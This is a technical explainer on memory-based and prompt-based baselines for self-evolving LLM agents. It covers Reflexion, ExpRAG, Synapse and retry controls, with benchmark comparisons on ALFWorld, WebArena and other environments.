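# Memory-based and prompt-based baselines for self-evolving LLM agents

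## The loop a memory baseline runs

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and returns text. An LLM agent is a program that calls such a model repeatedly to complete a task. The program sends the model a goal and a description of the current situation, and the model replies with an action. The program carries out the action in some environment (a website, a code repository, a simulated kitchen) and includes the result in the next request. This repeats until the task ends. The full record of one attempt, including its observations, reasoning and actions, is called a trajectory.

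Some agents improve over many tasks even though nobody retrains the model. They improve because the program saves text from earlier runs, such as a whole trajectory or a one-line lesson, and adds it to later prompts. Researchers use these methods as simple baselines that a more elaborate learning method should beat.

### Why nothing carries over by default

The model keeps no record of earlier requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless by default, so the developer resends the full conversation with every request. A newer option, in beta, keeps the conversation on the server, but the conversation expires five minutes after its last request. An agent can see its earlier steps within a task only because the program around it keeps resending them. When the task ends, the program drops the record, and the next task starts from the same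 prompt as the first. An agent that works this way is a no-memory agent.

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Every Monday it rediscovers the directory layout, and it retries the same fix that crashed the build on Friday.

The long-context baseline resends the full history to the model, across tasks as well as within them. It's a serious competitor while the history is short, but Du gives two reasons why it eventually fails. The history outgrows the context window, the most text the model can read at once. And even inside the window, models recall material from the middle of a long prompt less reliably than material at either end.

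### What "self-evolving" means here

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that drives its own learning, whereas in older pipelines engineers curated the data and scheduled the updates. Such an agent can change its model, tools or architecture as well as its memory. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for an agent that accumulates, retrieves and uses past experience without any change to the model's parameters. Reflexion, ExpeL, ReasoningBank and the other memory-based baselines all fit this narrower definition.

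"Evolving" overstates what happens. A store of text grows, or a program edits it, and the same frozen model reads a different prompt. If the store is deleted, the agent is back where it began. Because this approach needs no model updates, it works with models that a developer can reach only through a paid interface, as Microsoft's *EvoLib*, a 2026 system that turns past attempts into reusable skills, illustrates. However, every lesson has to be put into words, takes up room in the prompt and helps only if it affects what the model does.

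### A failed run

The following run is invented for illustration. Its wording follows ALFWorld, a text-only household simulator. The goal is *put a clean mug in coffeemachine*.

1. The agent goes to countertop 1. The observation lists a mug 1 and a knife 1.
2. It takes mug 1 from countertop 1.
3. It goes to coffeemachine 1.
4. It puts mug 1 in coffeemachine 1. The observation confirms the move, but the task does not end.
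5. It takes the mug out, puts it back and opens some cupboards, until the program stops the run after 31 actions.

The agent never washed the mug. After the second step, going to sinkbasin 1 and cleaning mug 1 with it would have been enough.

The record contains no description of the mistake. In *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), the simulator either confirms an action or replies "Nothing happens", and step 4 was a valid action. Finding the error requires comparing the word "clean" in the goal with the list of actions and noticing that the cleaning step is missing. Several memory methods ask a model to do this and write down the result.

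### One turn of the loop

Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, a benchmark that runs many memory methods under one protocol, supply a notation that covers nearly all of them. A memory-augmented agent is a tuple $(F, U, R, C)$:

- $F$ is the base model, which stays frozen.
- $R$ is the retrieval module, which picks entries out of memory.
- $C$ builds the prompt from the task and the retrieved entries.
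- $U$ updates the memory afterwards.

Tasks arrive as a stream $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, and $M_t$ is the state of the memory when task $x_t$ arrives. Let the mug task be $x_t$.

**Search.** The system fetches $R_t = R(M_t, x_t)$. Du notes that the default method is embedding retrieval. A second, smaller model, the encoder, turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The system encodes every stored entry, encodes the new task when it arrives, and returns the $k$ entries whose vectors are closest to the task's, called the top-k. Wei and colleagues give every method the same encoder and set $k$ to 4 by default.

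Suppose an agent's new task involves washing a mug, and its memory holds one run that put a clean plate on a shelf and another that put a mug on a desk. Retrieval may well return both, the first because it also involves washing and the second because it also involves a mug. Only the first would help. Retrieval uses similarity as a proxy for usefulness, and Du regards the gap between the two, rather than storage, as the bottleneck for large memories.

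**Synthesis.** The system builds the prompt, $C_t = C(x_t, R_t)$, and the model produces an output, $\hat{y}_t = F(C_t)$. Evo-Memory's template for interactive tasks contains the environment's rules, a few fixed worked examples, the retrieved experience, the current goal, the recent actions and observations, and the output format, in that order. The worked examples are the same for every task, so they don't count as memory. The no-memory agent's prompt should also include them, since otherwise the comparison attributes their effect to memory. For the mug task, $\hat{y}_t$ is the whole trajectory, which takes one call to $F$ per action.

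In the **evolve** step, the system forms a new entry $m_t = h(x_t, \hat{y}_t, f_t)$ from the task, the output and the feedback, which in this example are the goal, the 31 actions and the word "failed". The function $h$ may keep all of this or only one sentence about sinks. The update $U$ then produces the new memory, $M_{t+1} = U(M_t, m_t)$. It can append the entry, compress the store, or overwrite something old when space is limited. The next task, say *clean some plate and put it in cabinet*, runs with $M_{t+1}$.

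A no-memory agent has an empty $M_t$ at every $t$. In a long-context baseline, $R$ returns the whole of $M_t$ and $U$ only appends. Wei and colleagues' simple baseline, ExpRAG, retrieves the top-k past runs, shows them to the model and appends the new run, so that $M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(x_t, \hat{y}_t, f_t)\}$. To interpret a paper's claimed gain from a new memory method, it helps to know which of the four components changed. If $F$ changed as well, the comparison shows little about memory.

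The meaning of $t$ varies between papers, which is easy to miss. In Evo-Memory's streams, $t$ counts tasks. Du uses almost the same equations for single steps, with the agent reading from memory before every action and writing to it afterward. In the mug example, retrieving once per task brings in advice about clean mugs and coffee machines at the start. Retrieving at every step could bring in advice when the agent is holding an unwashed mug, but it adds a search and some extra prompt text each time.

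The agent's actions determine what gets into the store, and the store affects what the agent does next, so a single bad entry can do damage for many steps, as Du warns. If the entry from the failed run reads "this coffee machine does not accept mugs", the next task about mugs and coffee machines will very probably retrieve it, and the resulting run will also go into memory.

### Three jobs that share one name

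Papers use "memory" for at least three different jobs, and a good result on one says little about the others.

**Retrying the same task.** In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent that fails a task writes a short text about what went wrong (a reflection) and tries the same task again, so $x_{t+1} = x_t$ in the notation above. The kitchen and the mug's place on the counter stay the same, so even the note "the mug is on countertop 1" is valuable. The fair comparison is a no-memory agent with the same number of attempts.

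**Carrying lessons to new tasks.** Here the next task is different, perhaps in a different house. A note like "the mug is on countertop 1" is useless or harmful, but "if the goal asks for a clean object, wash it before placing it" still helps. Wei and colleagues call this experience reuse. The fair comparison is with a no-memory agent on its first attempt at the same new tasks.

**Recalling facts about a user.** If a user mentioned last week that she drinks her coffee from the blue mug, the assistant should remember to fetch that one. Wei and colleagues call this conversational recall and distinguish it from experience reuse. In their example of a quadratic equation, recall retrieves the equation's solutions, while reuse retrieves the method of applying the quadratic formula. Tests of recall usually ask questions whose answers are somewhere in the record of past conversations.

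The surveys divide the field slightly differently. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) separates factual memory from experiential memory, which improves problem-solving through doing tasks, and working memory, which manages information within a single task. Retrying a task and transferring to new ones both seem to count as experiential, so that label alone isn't enough to tell which one a paper tested. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* comes closer to this distinction by separating adaptation within a test task from adaptation between test tasks. Wei and colleagues left systems that target only factual recall, such as MemoryBank, out of their benchmark, but included Mem0, which is known mainly for storing facts from conversations.

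### When the memory changes, and what it holds

Zhao and colleagues distinguish offline settings, where $M$ stays fixed during use, from online settings, where it changes as the agent works. ExpeL is their offline example, while Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank are online.

An offline memory is built from training tasks. ALFWorld suits this well, with 3,553 training tasks and a separate set of 134 test tasks in rooms the agent has not seen. Once the memory is fixed, the order of the test tasks makes no difference. An online memory needs no training set, but it starts empty, so it gives no help at first. Task order also matters, because a task can only help the ones after it. A result from a single ordering is therefore only one sample of an online method's performance.

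Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes agents that write to memory while they work, and a scheduled process called "dreaming" that reviews past sessions and reorganises the memory store between sessions. Developers can let this process edit the memory automatically or approve each change first.

The other distinction is what an entry contains. Raw experience is a stored trajectory, whole or nearly so, while condensed experience is a lesson, rule or summary that a model has written from trajectories. Zhao and colleagues define raw experience as coming from successful runs, which the agent can then imitate, and condensed experience as coming from both successes and failures. Under these definitions, the failed mug run leaves no raw entry, but it can leave a condensed one, such as the sentence about washing first. Condensed entries are shorter than raw ones, but they may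 drop details, and their quality depends on how well the model diagnosed what happened.

### Who decides that a run succeeded

Every version of the loop contains the feedback $f_t$, and its source matters as much as the design of the memory. Shinn and colleagues tried several:

- **The environment.** ALFWorld signals when the task is complete. It does not announce failure, so an agent that is stuck gets no signal at all.
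- **An answer key.** For question answering, the program checks the agent's answer for an exact match.
- **A hand-written rule.** In ALFWorld they treated a run as failing if the agent took the same action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. The mug run, at 31 actions, would trip the second part of that rule.
- **The model's own tests.** For programming tasks, the model writes unit tests and runs its code against them.
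- **An LLM judge.** A language model reads the attempt and decides whether it succeeded.

Evo-Memory uses correctness as feedback, so each method finds out whether it got the last task right. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a deployed agent often has no such feedback. The problem is worse when the agent can retry a task, because it then also uses the feedback to decide when to stop.

An LLM judge removes the need for an answer key but makes errors of its own. If the judge passes the mug run because the mug ended up in the coffee machine, the system stores a faulty trajectory as an example to copy. Anthropic's product tries to limit one source of error by giving the grader a written rubric and a separate context window, so that the agent's reasoning can't influence the grade. The grader can still pass the faulty run if the rubric doesn't mention washing the mug.

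### The recurring test environments

- **ALFWorld:** household tasks in text, of six types, such as heating, cooling or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere.
- **ScienceWorld:** a text simulation in which the agent carries out school-level science experiments.
- **WebArena:** tasks on working copies of real kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service.
- **HotpotQA:** about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia, where the answer depends on several supporting documents.
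- **SWE-bench Verified:** 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects, where the agent has to write a code change that passes the project's tests.
- **AIME:** problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with whole-number answers that a program can check exactly. One year's set has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer raises the score by more than three percentage points.

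## Retrying a task with written reflections (Reflexion)

In Reflexion, an agent reflects on a failed attempt before retrying the same task. Researchers still use it as a baseline three years later, though not always in the form Shinn and colleagues tested.

### The procedure

One cycle has four steps:

1. An actor attempts the task and produces a trajectory. In ALFWorld the actor is ReAct, a standard agent loop in which the model writes a brief thought before it acts.
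2. An evaluator scores the trajectory, using any of the success signals described earlier.
3. If the attempt failed, a self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections. It writes a few sentences on the mistake and on what to do instead.
4. The program adds those sentences to a buffer, resets the environment and runs the actor again with the buffer in its prompt.

*CoMem* (2026), a later method that builds on this loop, contains a compact formula for it:

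$$y_k \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, r_{1:k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the task, $y_k$ is the $k$-th attempt and $r_{1:k-1}$ are the reflections on all earlier attempts. In practice, Shinn and colleagues kept only the last three reflections for ALFWorld and HotpotQA, and one for programming, to keep the prompt short. A programming agent also sees its previous code and the test results. In ALFWorld, the agent sees only the reflections from earlier attempts, not the old trajectories.

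The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out. In ALFWorld, a rule triggers reflection when the agent repeats actions or takes too many.

For the failed coffee-machine run, a good reflection might read as follows (this one is invented):

> The goal required a clean mug. I put mug 1 in coffeemachine 1 without washing it, so the task did not end. Next time I will take mug 1 from countertop 1, clean it with sinkbasin 1, and then put it in coffeemachine 1.

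The model could also write "I should have tried a different mug" from the same record, and the word "failed" gives it no reason to prefer one reflection over the other.

Shinn and colleagues report a case in which an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial it went to desk 1, took the mug first anyway, and turned on the lamp. The diagnosis was wrong, and the agent seems to have succeeded because it remembered the lamp's location.

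### The 2023 experiments

The original experiments used models that are now several generations old, so the designs matter more than the scores.

On ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues gave a GPT-3 agent up to 12 trials on each of 134 tasks. With reflections, it solved 130 (97%), about 22 percentage points more than a baseline that also reset the environment and retried but did not reflect. The baseline stopped improving between trials 6 and 7. These counts include every task the agent solved in any trial so far.

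Reflexion tested its agent on 100 HotpotQA questions, with the answer key as the success signal. The agent retried until it had failed three times in a row. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% when the agent had to search Wikipedia, and from 68% to 80% when it received the supporting passages. Retrying with a reflection gave accuracy 8 points higher than retrying with the most recent trajectory. No baseline solved a question on a retry after missing it the first time.

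On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Reflexion's feedback came from up to six unit tests that the model wrote itself. Accuracy in Python rose to 91.0%, from 80.1% with a single generation per problem. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, Reflexion scored 77.1% in Python, against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone, probably because the model wrote bad tests. Code that passed the model's tests was still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, against 1.4% on HumanEval.

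The ablation used the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust:

| Unit tests | Reflection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 60% |
| yes | no | 60% |
| no | yes | 52% |
| yes | yes | 68% |

Neither part helped alone, but the 8-point difference amounts to only four of the 50 problems, which is weak evidence for a claim about mechanism. Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online store, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving.

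### How much comes from trying again?

Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time, and its attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-0.3)^k$, which is 88% for six attempts, even though it has learned nothing. Real gains from retrying are smaller, because many tasks are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, but they are still substantial. A score for Reflexion after several trials therefore needs a control with the same number of trials and the same success signal but no reflections. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends such direct retries as a standard baseline for self-evolving agents.

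*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) includes a two-trial Reflexion baseline in which the second trial is an ordinary fresh attempt if the reflection is empty. Leaving the reflection empty every time is an easy way to build the retry control.

Potamitis and Arora (2025), in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, tested each method with a fixed dollar budget on HumanEval, HotpotQA and Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. Plain step-by-step prompting with retries was more cost-efficient than Reflexion and solved 94% of the Game of 24 puzzles. But Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion to overtake simple retries on HumanEval with a larger budget. They also concede that retrying requires a way to check answers, which isn't available for questions like HotpotQA's outside a benchmark.

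*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test by matching the number of attempts instead. It gave every method the same first trial and up to five more on WebShop and MiniWoB, a collection of small browser tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within six trials.

| Model | MiniWoB, retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
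| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50.0 | 46.0 |

Retrying alone raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's MiniWoB score from about 75% on the first trial to 87.3%, and reflections added another 1.6 points. On WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano gained 16 points with reflections (95% interval: 8 to 25 points). With GLM-4.7-FlashX, Reflexion did worse than retrying alone in both environments. Bai and colleagues gave both methods the same number of trials but not the same number of tokens, so the comparison doesn't account for Reflexion's extra model calls.

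They also reran ALFWorld and HotpotQA with GPT-4o-mini, varying how often the agent saw the reflections it had accumulated. On HotpotQA, the agent finished at 49% when it always saw them and 50% when it never did. Without reflections, it recovered 14 questions it had first missed, which contradicts the 2023 finding that such retries recover none. On ALFWorld, it finished at 76.1% when it always saw its reflections, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when it saw them three times out of four. The agent that always saw its reflections solved 15 ALFWorld tasks that the agent without them missed, but missed 13 that the agent without them solved.

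Reflection made the agent less likely to repeat a failed run action for action, and exact repeats never succeeded. But it can make every later attempt rely on the same wrong explanation. *CoMem* similarly reports that reflections tend to restate a single account because the model that failed also writes them.

The best evidence that reflection helps beyond retrying comes from *RMSWeb* (2026), which collects successful runs as training data for web agents. It compared teacher-guided retries with and without reflection on more than 1,500 tasks that had failed once. By the fifth round, 33.6% of tasks had two successful runs with reflection, against 20.9% without. Retrying alone therefore doesn't explain every gain from reflection, though the size of the remaining gain depends heavily on the model and the task.

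### Can a model find its own mistakes?

The program uses the success signal to decide when to stop, and the reflection model learns from it that there is a mistake to look for. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models with and without this signal. The models answered a question, reviewed the answer and answered again. When the answer key was used to decide whether to continue, GPT-4's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 49% to 59%. When the models had to decide for themselves, GPT-4 fell to 43% after two rounds, and GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

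"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" lists Reflexion among the methods whose gains depended on access to the correct answers. That criticism is right about HotpotQA but much weaker elsewhere, because any ALFWorld agent can see that a task has ended, and on HumanEval the model wrote its own tests. In the Rust ablation, the model reflected without tests and solved 52% of the problems, compared with 60% for the baseline. This fits well with the critique's finding that models don't improve their reasoning when they correct themselves without external feedback.

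Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives an identity that makes the disagreement easier to follow. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and $H$ the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)R - aH.$$

With an answer key, $H$ is zero because the program never revises a right answer, so the score cannot fall. Without a key, a strong model has many right answers that revision could break. At $a = 0.95$, breaking 2% of the right answers outweighs repairing 35% of the errors.

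Zhang measured this on 29 open-weight models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes/no reading questions), but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics). Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K even though revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong, because its initial accuracy was 17.4% and it had few right answers to lose.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) reply to Huang and colleagues that the benefit of self-correction depends on the task. They tested five newer models without any outside feedback. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On the harder reasoning benchmarks, that share reached 13.25%. Gains were small for the strongest model, Gemini Pro. In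 the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse.

These papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) had already concluded that self-correction works where reliable external feedback exists, and that some tasks are unusually suited to it. The quality of the feedback also matters. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) found modest gains when models debugged their own code, and substantially larger ones when a stronger model wrote the feedback. A Reflexion baseline may therefore perform better if a stronger model writes the reflections, but comparing it with other methods would no longer be like for like.

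### Reflexion as a cross-task baseline

Newer memory methods carry lessons over to new tasks, but the original Reflexion does not, so researchers have to adapt it to use it as a baseline for these methods.

One option is to compare Reflexion with other methods without adjusting for its extra attempt. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) gives Reflexion one retry per task and at most three reflections, but gives no retry to ExpeL, which carries rules between tasks. Any performance gap between the two could therefore come from the second attempt, the different memory, or both.

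The other option is to write reflections on training tasks and show them on new ones. This removes the retry confound, since each test task gets one attempt. Reflections then have to apply across tasks, since the location of a particular mug no longer helps.

*Reflection-Based Memory For Web navigation Agents* (2025) describes a version of this method that puts the five most similar reflections in each prompt, evaluated on 70 WebArena test tasks. The success rate was 11 points higher than the no-memory agent's, but ordinary summaries gave the same gain. On tasks the no-memory agent had previously failed, success rose by 28 points. This kind of comparison overstates the benefit of any method, because a fresh attempt without memory would also solve some of those tasks.

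Reflexion can also hurt performance on new tasks. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on held-out tasks with the model Qwen2.5-14B. ALFWorld success rose from 46.27% to 67.16%, but the mean WebShop score fell from 41.77 to 25.24, which is negative transfer (a loss caused by remembered material). In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a simplified Reflexion improved for two generations and then fell below its starting point. The researchers attribute the decline to drift toward the training tasks, with no validation step to reject bad changes.

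### The APEX comparison

*APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares its new method with several of these baselines on the same model and tasks. The transcript agent sees its past episodes in full and drops the oldest when the context window fills. The Reflexion agent sees a short reflection on each earlier episode. EvoTest, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, rewrites the agent's prompt, memory and tools between episodes and keeps the changes that raise the score. ACE maintains an editable playbook of strategies. APEX keeps a map of milestones, including promising ones the agent has not yet tried.

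The first environment was Jericho, a set of text-adventure games. Each agent played each game for 50 episodes of up to 120 steps. Scores are means over the last five episodes. Agents used Gemini 3 Flash unless the row names another model.

| Game | No memory | Transcripts | Reflexion | EvoTest | ACE | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zork1 | 39.8 | 46.0 | 59.8 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 73.0 |
| Balances | 11.0 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
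| Zork3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Temple | 6.2 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 20.8 |
| Pentari | 6.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 46.0 |
| Ludicorp | 13.6 | 17.0 | 35.0 | 48.0 | 19.2 | 58.8 |
| Deephome | 17.2 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 56.8 | 8.4 | 103.4 |
| Detective | 70.0 | 130.0 | 144.0 | 314.0 | 198.0 | 322.0 |
| Ztuu | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 29.0 |
| Zork1, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.0 | 15.8 | 37.8 | 50.8 | 43.3 | 64.4 |
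| Pentari, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 10.0 | 43.0 |
| Ztuu, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 1.5 | 29.0 |
| Zork1, GPT-5-mini | 35.0 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 43.6 | 37.4 | 59.8 |
| Pentari, GPT-5-mini | 5.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 | 42.0 |
| Ztuu, GPT-5-mini | 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 4.8 | 19.2 |

With Gemini 3 Flash, Reflexion beat both the no-memory and transcript baselines on all nine games, but some of the margins are weak evidence of a real difference because scores varied widely. Its Detective score, for example, had a standard deviation of 98.4. With GPT-5-mini, Reflexion did not beat the no-memory agent on Pentari or Ztuu.

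These are averages over late episodes, not counts of tasks ever solved, so extra attempts don't inflate them. In a small maze and three of the games, Li and colleagues found that Reflexion usually had a higher average than the no-memory agent but a lower best score, so the ranking depends on whether one reports an average or a best-of-$k$ score. Reflexion settled on a route worth 40 points and never found the 80-point room that the no-memory agent sometimes reached, which they call exploration collapse.

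The second environment was WebArena, where Gemini 3 Flash attempted each of the 812 tasks five times. In each cell, the first number is the success rate over the last three attempts, in percent, and the second is the rate on tasks where the agent had experience only of other tasks.

| Site | No memory | Transcripts | Reflexion | EvoTest | ACE | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 34.7 / 33.9 | 39.1 / 37.5 | 34.1 / 32.8 | 38.9 / 37.5 | 35.9 / 26.6 | 42.9 / 41.7 |
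| Reddit | 45.7 / 44.5 | 53.8 / 52.7 | 36.2 / 34.9 | 50.9 / 47.7 | 52.5 / 46.5 | 68.2 / 56.6 |
| GitLab | 36.3 / 35.9 | 53.9 / 53.2 | 50.8 / 49.5 | 54.4 / 53.4 | 51.6 / 50.5 | 60.2 / 55.9 |
| Shop administration | 44.8 / 43.9 | 53.2 / 53.1 | 46.7 / 46.2 | 53.8 / 52.7 | 52.4 / 48.9 | 55.1 / 52.7 |
| Map | 56.3 / 49.2 | 55.2 / 55.1 | 54.2 / 48.6 | 52.9 / 50.4 | 55.7 / 51.4 | 57.6 / 56.0 |
| Overall | 42.3 | 50.5 | 44.3 | 49.9 | 48.6 | 55.9 |

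The ranking from the games reverses on WebArena, where transcripts beat Reflexion on every site under both conditions and came second overall to APEX. One plausible reason is that a transcript keeps the exact clicks of a successful run for the agent to copy, while a reflection drops them. Reflexion did worse than no memory on three of the five sites. Cost gives little reason to choose either method, since the full run cost $306 with Reflexion and $320 with transcripts, compared with $278 without memory.

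## Reusing past runs as examples

In the APEX comparison, WebArena agents that saw transcripts of their earlier runs beat agents that saw reflections. But most old runs have little to do with the current task, so the simplest memory that carries over to new tasks saves the runs and shows the model only a few of them as worked examples to imitate.

### Synapse

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Synapse*, built an early version for agents that operate web pages. It has three parts.

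*State abstraction* shortens what the agent sees. One raw web page could fill the context window of a 2023 model, so an LLM first cuts each page down to what matters for the task, using a few pairs of raw and cleaned pages as examples. If the pages are too long for the LLM to cut directly, it writes a short program to do it.

*Trajectory-as-exemplar prompting* gives the model full records of successful runs, each written as a task followed by alternating observations and actions. The current run comes last, in the same format, and the model continues it. The model can also produce several actions at once. For example, when the task is to delete a file from a terminal, it types the listing command and presses enter without checking the page in between.

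Synapse chooses which runs to show using its *exemplar memory*, which stores each run under a vector made from the task description and the starting page. It encodes a new task the same way and retrieves the runs with the nearest vectors. On MiniWoB++, an extended version of the MiniWoB browser tasks, it retrieves three runs, finds the most common kind of task among them, and shows the examples for that kind, so one bad match doesn't affect the choice if the other two agree.

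With GPT-3.5, Synapse averaged 99.2% success on 64 MiniWoB++ tasks, using demonstrations from only 48 of them. On Mind2Web, a dataset of human demonstrations on real websites, the previous best prompting method got 17.4% of steps right for new tasks on familiar sites. Showing the model fewer page elements raised this to 25.2%, even though the shorter pages contained the correct element only 53% of the time, against 86% before. Using whole runs as fixed examples raised it to 29.2%, and retrieving the examples by similarity raised it to 30.6%. Retrieval therefore added 1.4 of the 13.2 points. Most of this gain had little to do with memory, which matters when Synapse is used as a memory baseline, as it still is in *LifeMem* (2026). Its stored runs were also demonstrations collected beforehand, not the agent's own.

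### ExpRAG and ExpRecent

ExpRAG, the simple baseline from Wei and colleagues, leaves out the page-cutting and lets the agent fill its own memory. It runs the loop described earlier in its plainest form:

1. When a task ends, a template turns the task, the run and the feedback into one text entry, and the system appends it to memory.
2. When the next task arrives, embedding retrieval scores every entry by its similarity to the task and picks the top-k.
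3. The prompt lists the chosen entries from most to least similar, cut to fit a length limit.

ExpRecent shows the agent condensed records of the latest runs instead of searching for similar ones, which makes it a useful control for ExpRAG. If the two score about the same, the agent probably benefits from seeing any recent run, and the similarity search isn't adding much.

The failed coffee-machine run would leave different entries in each memory (the wording is invented):

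| Method | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Synapse | Nothing, because it stores only successful runs. |
| ExpRecent | "Goal: put a clean mug in coffeemachine. Took mug 1 from countertop 1, put it in coffeemachine 1, took it out, put it back, opened cupboards. Failed after 31 actions." Newer runs soon push this out. |
| ExpRAG | The goal, all 31 actions with their observations, and the word "failed". |

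If a later attempt washed the mug, Synapse would store the goal and six actions: go to countertop 1, take mug 1, go to sinkbasin 1, clean mug 1, go to coffeemachine 1, put mug 1 in it. The entry doesn't include the reason for washing the mug, so the next agent has to infer it from the example.

### What the examples cost

The program resends the prompt at every step, so the model rereads every example each time. If a task takes $n$ steps, the prompt without memory averages $b$ tokens, and each of the $k$ stored runs in the prompt adds $\ell$ tokens, the model reads about $n(b + k\ell)$ tokens per task.

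Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) measured these quantities in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* for an ExpRAG agent on ALFWorld, using Ministral 3-8B, a small open-weight model. The last column below is the product of their two averages.

| Runs shown | Prompt tokens per step | Steps per task | Tokens read per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 490 | 48.0 | 23,500 |
| 1 | 1,852 | 34.4 | 63,700 |
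| 2 | 3,097 | 29.8 | 92,300 |
| 4 | 5,598 | 25.7 | 143,900 |
| 5 | 6,866 | 25.0 | 171,700 |

Each stored run adds roughly 1,300 tokens to every step. The examples shorten the task, but not by enough to offset the added tokens. With one run in the prompt, the agent would have to finish in under 13 steps to read fewer tokens than it does without memory.

With four past runs in the prompt, the model processed six times as many tokens, but the whole test took only 28% longer. This is partly because the agent took fewer steps. Another likely reason is that the retrieved runs stay unchanged at the front of the prompt, so the model can reuse its earlier computation on them. An agent that fetches new examples at every step can't reuse computation this way.

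ALFWorld is also a cheap case, because its observations are a sentence or two long. Raw web pages would cost far more.

### How many runs, and how much of each

In the same experiments, Ministral's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 4.5% with no examples to 39.3% with one, 51.0% with two and 64.2% with four. On ScienceWorld, it rose from 10.4% with no examples to 26.6% with one and 34.7% with two, then fell to 33.6% with four. Ferraz and colleagues chose two examples as the best trade-off.

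These gains probably overstate the benefit of memory. The stored runs came from scripted experts, not from the agent. The no-memory prompt listed commands but included no worked example, so some of the improvement must come from the model learning what a valid command looks like. A few fixed examples would also have taught it that.

The other way to save tokens is to show the agent less of each run. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Retrieval* by fixing which run the agent received and changing only its form. They collected 623 successful runs from WebArena, WorkArena (office software) and AppWorld (everyday apps), and rewrote their tasks into 2,391 new ones that kept the workflow but usually changed details such as names, files and dates. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, saw the whole run, a summary written in advance, or a short note written for the new task. The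 note listed the steps that still applied, the values to look up again, when to ignore the old run, and a final check.

| What the agent saw | Average success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 15,200 |
| Summary | 47.9% | 8,100 |
| Whole run | 51.6% | 18,400 |
| Note for this task | 62.3% | 9,400 |

The token totals include the tokens used to write the note. They average under 900 tokens per model call, so they seem to include resent text only once and can't be compared with the ALFWorld figures above.

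The summary gave about 70% of the gain from the whole run and used less than half the tokens. The note did better than both, but the set-up favours memory in general because each new task was a rewrite of a stored one. The search returned the original task in its top five results 95.6% of the time, and few real memory banks will contain such close matches.

Whole runs also helped less as they got longer. Stored runs of 5 to 10 actions added 18.4 points, but those with more than 35 added only 2.9. Length may not be the whole cause, because the tasks matched with long runs were also much harder.

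### Should the bank include failures?

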